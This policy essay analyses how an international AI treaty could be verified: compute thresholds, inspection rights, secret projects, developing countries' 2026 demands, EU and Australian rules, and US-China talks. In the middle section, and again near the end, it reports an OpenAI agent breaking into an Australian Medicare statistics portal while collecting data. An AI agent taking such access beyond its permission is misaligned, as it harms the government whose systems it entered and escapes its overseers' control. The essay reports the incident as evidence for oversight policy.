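After three years, the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP would fall to about 3.7×10²⁰, which 16 H100s could reach in 13 hours. The limit on unmonitored clusters would fall from 16 H100s to less than one. Inspectors would have to visit many universities and small firms that the treaty did not originally cover, while companies could still use their old models. The draft bans research into better algorithms to prevent this, but the ban may not stop all progress.

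The draft lets the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular reviews by an expert panel, so the choice of panel members would be important. Belfield prefers a threshold that rises over time so that it covers only a few frontier models. This would spare smaller developers, but increasingly capable models would escape inspection as algorithms improved.

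Export controls can also determine where inspectors go. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that concentrating chips through such controls reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Under a neutral threshold, countries with few chips would face few inspections, but only because others had refused to sell to them.

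Secret government projects are the hardest to cover. The draft applies to them but gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter to national security. Any party could use this provision, though countries with large military and intelligence services would have the most to protect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment could make the agreement less viable if governments saw it as unfair.

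Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why secrecy may matter more for AI than for missiles. A cyber weapon may stop working once an opponent knows about it, while explosives are just as powerful after inspectors count them. Great powers would therefore have a stronger reason to keep inspectors away from military AI than from missile bases.

A secret project could also be fairly small. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. At the speeds used above, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. They would cost a little over $30 million at the 2025 price. The technical body would rely mainly on national intelligence to find such a site, and Brazil is far less able to search for one in Nevada than the United States is to search for one in Brazil. If Brazil did find it,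 the United States could still veto the inspection.

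## Would states without frontier AI accept inspections that frontier powers escape?

No AI treaty provides for inspections yet, so no government has accepted or refused unequal ones. The evidence is indirect and consists of what officials say about a few countries controlling AI, what their governments demand of foreign AI companies, and how states reacted to unequal nuclear rules. Demands on companies are better evidence than speeches, because a country can lose investment by making them.

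### What governments asked for in 2026

In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the first global AI summit held in a developing country. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the opening ceremony that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, 2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil called control of algorithms and infrastructure by a few "domination" (Dias, *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, 2026). He also said that no other forum could replace the UN (ANBA, *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*).

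India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, came closer to asking for inspection. In the transcript published as Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1* (2026), he wanted a "glass box" instead of a black box, with safety rules that people can see and verify.

The summit's declaration contained little of this. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported 86 signatories and no concrete commitment to regulate. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives a later total of 92 countries, including the United States and China, and finds that the text never uses the word "safety". Dias notes that it doesn't mention the UN either. Lula still endorsed it, which suggests that joining the agreement mattered more to Brazil than having its arguments reflected in the text.

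In July, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said there that AI governance could not succeed if only the most technologically capable shaped it. China joined the bloc's statement, although it is itself a frontier power and the most detailed draft treaty would make it one of the two governments in charge.

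The table sorts the demands by what they would mean for inspection. The Indonesian and Pakistani remarks come from a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The demand about data comes from *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, a research body that developing countries run together.

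| Demand | Who made it | Consequence for an inspection treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A say in writing the rules | Pakistan, on behalf of countries that have "just started climbing" | A council of two governments would be hard to accept |
| Help before duties | Indonesia: "capacity before compliance" | Inspections would begin only after money, training and chips had arrived |
| Control over national data | South Centre, which wants training data treated as "a sovereign resource" | Foreign inspectors could not freely read the data behind a model |
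| Proof that AI systems are safe | India | More inspection, mostly of foreign companies |

None of these statements contains an objection to inspectors. India's minister at the dialogue, Kirti Vardhan Singh, asked the world to close "glaring capacity gaps" so developing countries could take part in governance, according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. A month earlier, India's UN ambassador had asked the UN's scientific panel on AI not to focus only on risks (Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Bahrain even said it was leading early work on a study for a global AI treaty.

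This silence is weak evidence of consent, because nobody at either meeting proposed sending inspectors. West Germany and Japan complained in the 1960s about a particular article in a draft treaty, and these governments had no such article to complain about. The Group of 77 also asked for "full respect for national sovereignty" and for "policy space", and a government could later cite either phrase to justify turning inspectors away.

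### The case for accepting

If the threshold were high, most governments would have nothing for inspectors to examine. A duty that began at 10²⁶ FLOP, Belfield's starting point, would require nothing of the Maldives. But the 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would cover many other countries. Modi said in February that India's national AI programme had 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and would add 24,000 within six months. Slovakia was building a national supercomputer, and Kazakhstan was planning a one-gigawatt data centre.

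A country's position can also change quickly. Suppose India's 38,000 chips were all H100s, working as one cluster at half their top speed:

*38,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second*

*time to 10²⁶ FLOP ≈ 5.3 million seconds, or about two months*

India's actual chips are a mixture, and it rents them to start-ups, so it could not do this today. But a government planning on this scale can't assume that a high threshold will always exempt it.

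States that depend on imported chips have another reason to accept inspections. Data centres abroad already have to give customer records to their American suppliers, and a government that disliked a treaty might still accept its checks to keep receiving chips. It would then be complying without much belief that the rule was fair.

Governments without frontier developers also face the danger. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting public health data broke into an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI noticed only in August and emailed a general government address on 10 September, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The harm was minor, but Australia had not built the agent and had no way to monitor it.

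The Australian case, however, supports inspecting OpenAI rather than laboratories in Sydney. The NPT protects states from their neighbours, but Brazil has no more reason to fear a superintelligence built in Argentina than one built elsewhere. A treaty that exempted the United States and China would leave out the places where the danger is greatest, so it would offer other states less protection than the NPT does.

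This could change as training gets cheaper. If a modest-sized laboratory could build a dangerous model, or if American companies moved their riskiest work to countries without inspectors, each government would gain more from inspections in other countries.

### The case for refusing

Under the NPT, states give up a weapon that most of them never wanted, and they keep their reactors. A limit on training large models would restrict the civil technology itself. In New Delhi, Kenya's technology minister argued that true access means access to computing power, data, skills and research, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026). The Group of 77 said in Geneva that the next divide would be over the capacity to shape AI, not just use it. The ban on large new training runs that Scher and colleagues propose would come close to the outcome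 these governments say they want to avoid.

States with little AI also have secrets to protect. A Brazilian hospital network might be training a model on patient records, and under the same draft those records could reach the US and Chinese governments. Pakistan told the Geneva meeting that its planned policy treats data as a national asset held in trust for its people. A minister who had said this would struggle to explain the treaty at home.

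Exemption from inspection is also a mark of status. India objected to the nuclear powers' privileges on those grounds for thirty years, but its officials have not made the same argument about AI inspection, and doing so may no longer serve its interests. Dias reports that India has joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on the AI supply chain, while Brazil took no part in the talks on it. India might prefer to bargain for a place among the inspectors, much as it stopped attacking the nuclear powers' privileges in 2005 and asked to share them.

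Most governments would probably sign such an agreement, as they did with the NPT. Those that might not are the ones with the money, electricity and ambition to build very large data centres, such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states, which inspectors would have the most reason to visit. Acceptance of the Additional Protocol followed the same pattern. But this prediction is uncertain, because the NPT did not limit anything that nearly every government wants its own industry to make.

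### Pressure in the other direction

Governments without the most capable AI have started to examine the companies that do have it. The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can:

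- demand documents from the developer
- evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary
- order the developer to reduce a risk, or to withdraw the model from the European market
- impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Europe's rules apply equally to OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but most of the models above the threshold are American or Chinese. In effect, a group of countries behind the frontier has given itself powers over frontier companies whose governments had no vote on it. Singh and colleagues recount that the US vice president complained at the 2025 Paris summit, warning that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation.

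The EU's powers have limits that an inspection treaty would need to overcome. They depend on a company wanting to sell in Europe, so a developer can escape them by keeping its model out. They don't allow European officials to enter a data centre in Texas. They mostly don't reach models that companies use only internally, and the act excludes AI systems made solely for military or national security purposes.

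Australia has gone less far but moved faster. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* describes how a parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in early October. A week later, the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies could see the models early. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

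On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that a new regulator will evaluate models independently. UA.News, relaying *The Guardian*, reports a weaker commitment, to consider requiring companies to report incidents and allow independent evaluation. The difference matters because the legislation isn't due until 2027, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia also has modest bargaining power, because a company that dislikes its conditions for training can train elsewhere.

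A more radical proposal would have middle powers combine their bargaining power in a binding treaty. Its designers fear that these countries will otherwise have to attach themselves to a superpower and hope that it respects their independence after winning the race. The treaty would work roughly as follows:

1. It takes effect once its members have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population.
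2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
3. If a country does dangerous AI research without accepting verification, all members raise the penalties together, from sanctions to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members may claim a right of self-defence against such research.

The entry conditions are less demanding than they sound. The EU has very roughly 17 percent of world GDP and 6 percent of world population, and India has 4 and 18 percent, so the two alone could barely meet both conditions. The members could also do serious damage by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines.

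But many likely members depend on American chips and American military protection, and Washington could threaten to withdraw both. Canada's AI minister told the New Delhi summit that countries need options beyond choosing "between a hegemon and a hyperscaler", meaning a dominant state or a giant cloud company. Wanting other options falls far short of joining an embargo against the dominant state. The designers concede that economic isolation may fail once a superpower thinks victory is near.

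The self-defence clause is the worst part of the plan. No coalition could safely bomb a data centre in the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons, but a coalition could bomb one in a small country. The treaty would therefore allow force mainly against weak states, even though it is meant to restrain powerful ones.

### What the frontier powers have accepted

The United States and China have accepted much less than they would need to ask of others. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Foreign governments can't invoke it. The American speaker in Geneva had already told other countries that voluntary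 co-operation with industry was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up.

The two governments also agreed in September to hold talks on AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (Sputnik 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that when the White House announced the channel, it did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share.

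| Arrangement | Who checks whom | Basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission checks developers that offer models in the EU | Law | Enforceable since August |
| Australian plans | A new regulator would check developers | Law, if parliament passes it | Legislation planned for 2027 |
| White House accord | Outside auditors check American companies | Voluntary promise | Signed in September |
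| US–China dialogue | Nobody, but each side would warn the other | Political agreement | Channel being set up |

Specialists don't expect the dialogue to produce much more soon. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former American security official, who thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Another analyst, Paul Triolo, says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for a warning. An AI agent broke into websites in Australia, which would not be a party to the channel.

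### Remedies and their costs

Inspecting the frontier states first would answer the double standard most directly. Inspectors could begin with the largest American and Chinese data centres, and other countries' duties could start after a fixed period, as developing countries' did under the Montreal Protocol. This delay would fit Indonesia's demand for capacity before compliance. But companies might move risky training to countries where inspections had not begun. Requiring every country to register its large clusters from the first day would reduce this risk, though how much would depend on how well the register could be checked. The United States and China would also have to agree to the arrangement, and other states can't compel them to.

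An equal right to request inspections would take away the frontier powers' control over who gets inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a large council majority can stop an inspection, and adopting that rule for AI would remove the veto that Scher and colleagues give the frontier powers. It would also expose American laboratories to requests from rivals who mainly wanted to see inside, so an AI treaty would need yearly quotas and managed access. An international staff with its own satellite images and electricity data could help governments with weak intelligence services decide where to look, though it would cost money.

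Mixed inspection teams may be less fair than they sound. If a treaty added an Indian to the American and Chinese inspectors who must approve a Brazilian training run, and all three had to agree, the Brazilian company would face three vetoes instead of two. If two approvals were enough, no single government could block the run, but the American and Indian inspectors might then approve an American project over China's objection. The voting rule therefore matters more than the inspectors' nationalities. Each extra inspector is also another person who might leak a method for building a dangerous model.

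Regional inspectorates would let neighbours check each other, as Brazil and Argentina do with their nuclear programmes through ABACC. That works partly because both countries have nuclear technology and specialists. Rwanda's minister told the Geneva meeting that 49 African countries had adopted a joint declaration on AI, but Chad's minister said his country still lacked a general framework for governing it. An African inspectorate might spend years recruiting people who could recognise a prohibited training run, and outsiders would still want to check its work.

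An appeal would help most when inspectors order a developer to pause. If the pause ended automatically whenever the developer appealed, a reckless one could finish training before the hearing. It would be safer to keep the pause in force and give a tribunal two or three weeks to decide, with compensation if the inspectors were wrong. But small companies can't afford weeks of idle chips, and someone would have to fund the compensation. The United States and China would also have to let other countries' judges overrule them.

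Guaranteed access to AI services comes closest to what developing countries have requested. Guterres wants a $3 billion global fund for skills, data and computing power. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the entire fund would buy roughly 96,000 chips, leaving nothing for buildings or electricity. India alone was aiming for 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Singh and colleagues. The fund could train officials and pay for some shared computers, but it would not compensate many countries for giving up the chance to build their own models.

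A promise of access to American or Chinese models would be worth more, and it would burden those countries' companies less than opening their laboratories. But Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, dispute the assumption that more access to AI is always good for a country. A provider can also cut off a service overnight, and India had the same worry about reactor fuel. The AI equivalent of a fuel reserve would be a copy of the model on servers in the user's own country, beyond the provider's control. Thieves could steal that copy, or its new owners could retrain it for uses the treaty was supposed to prevent.
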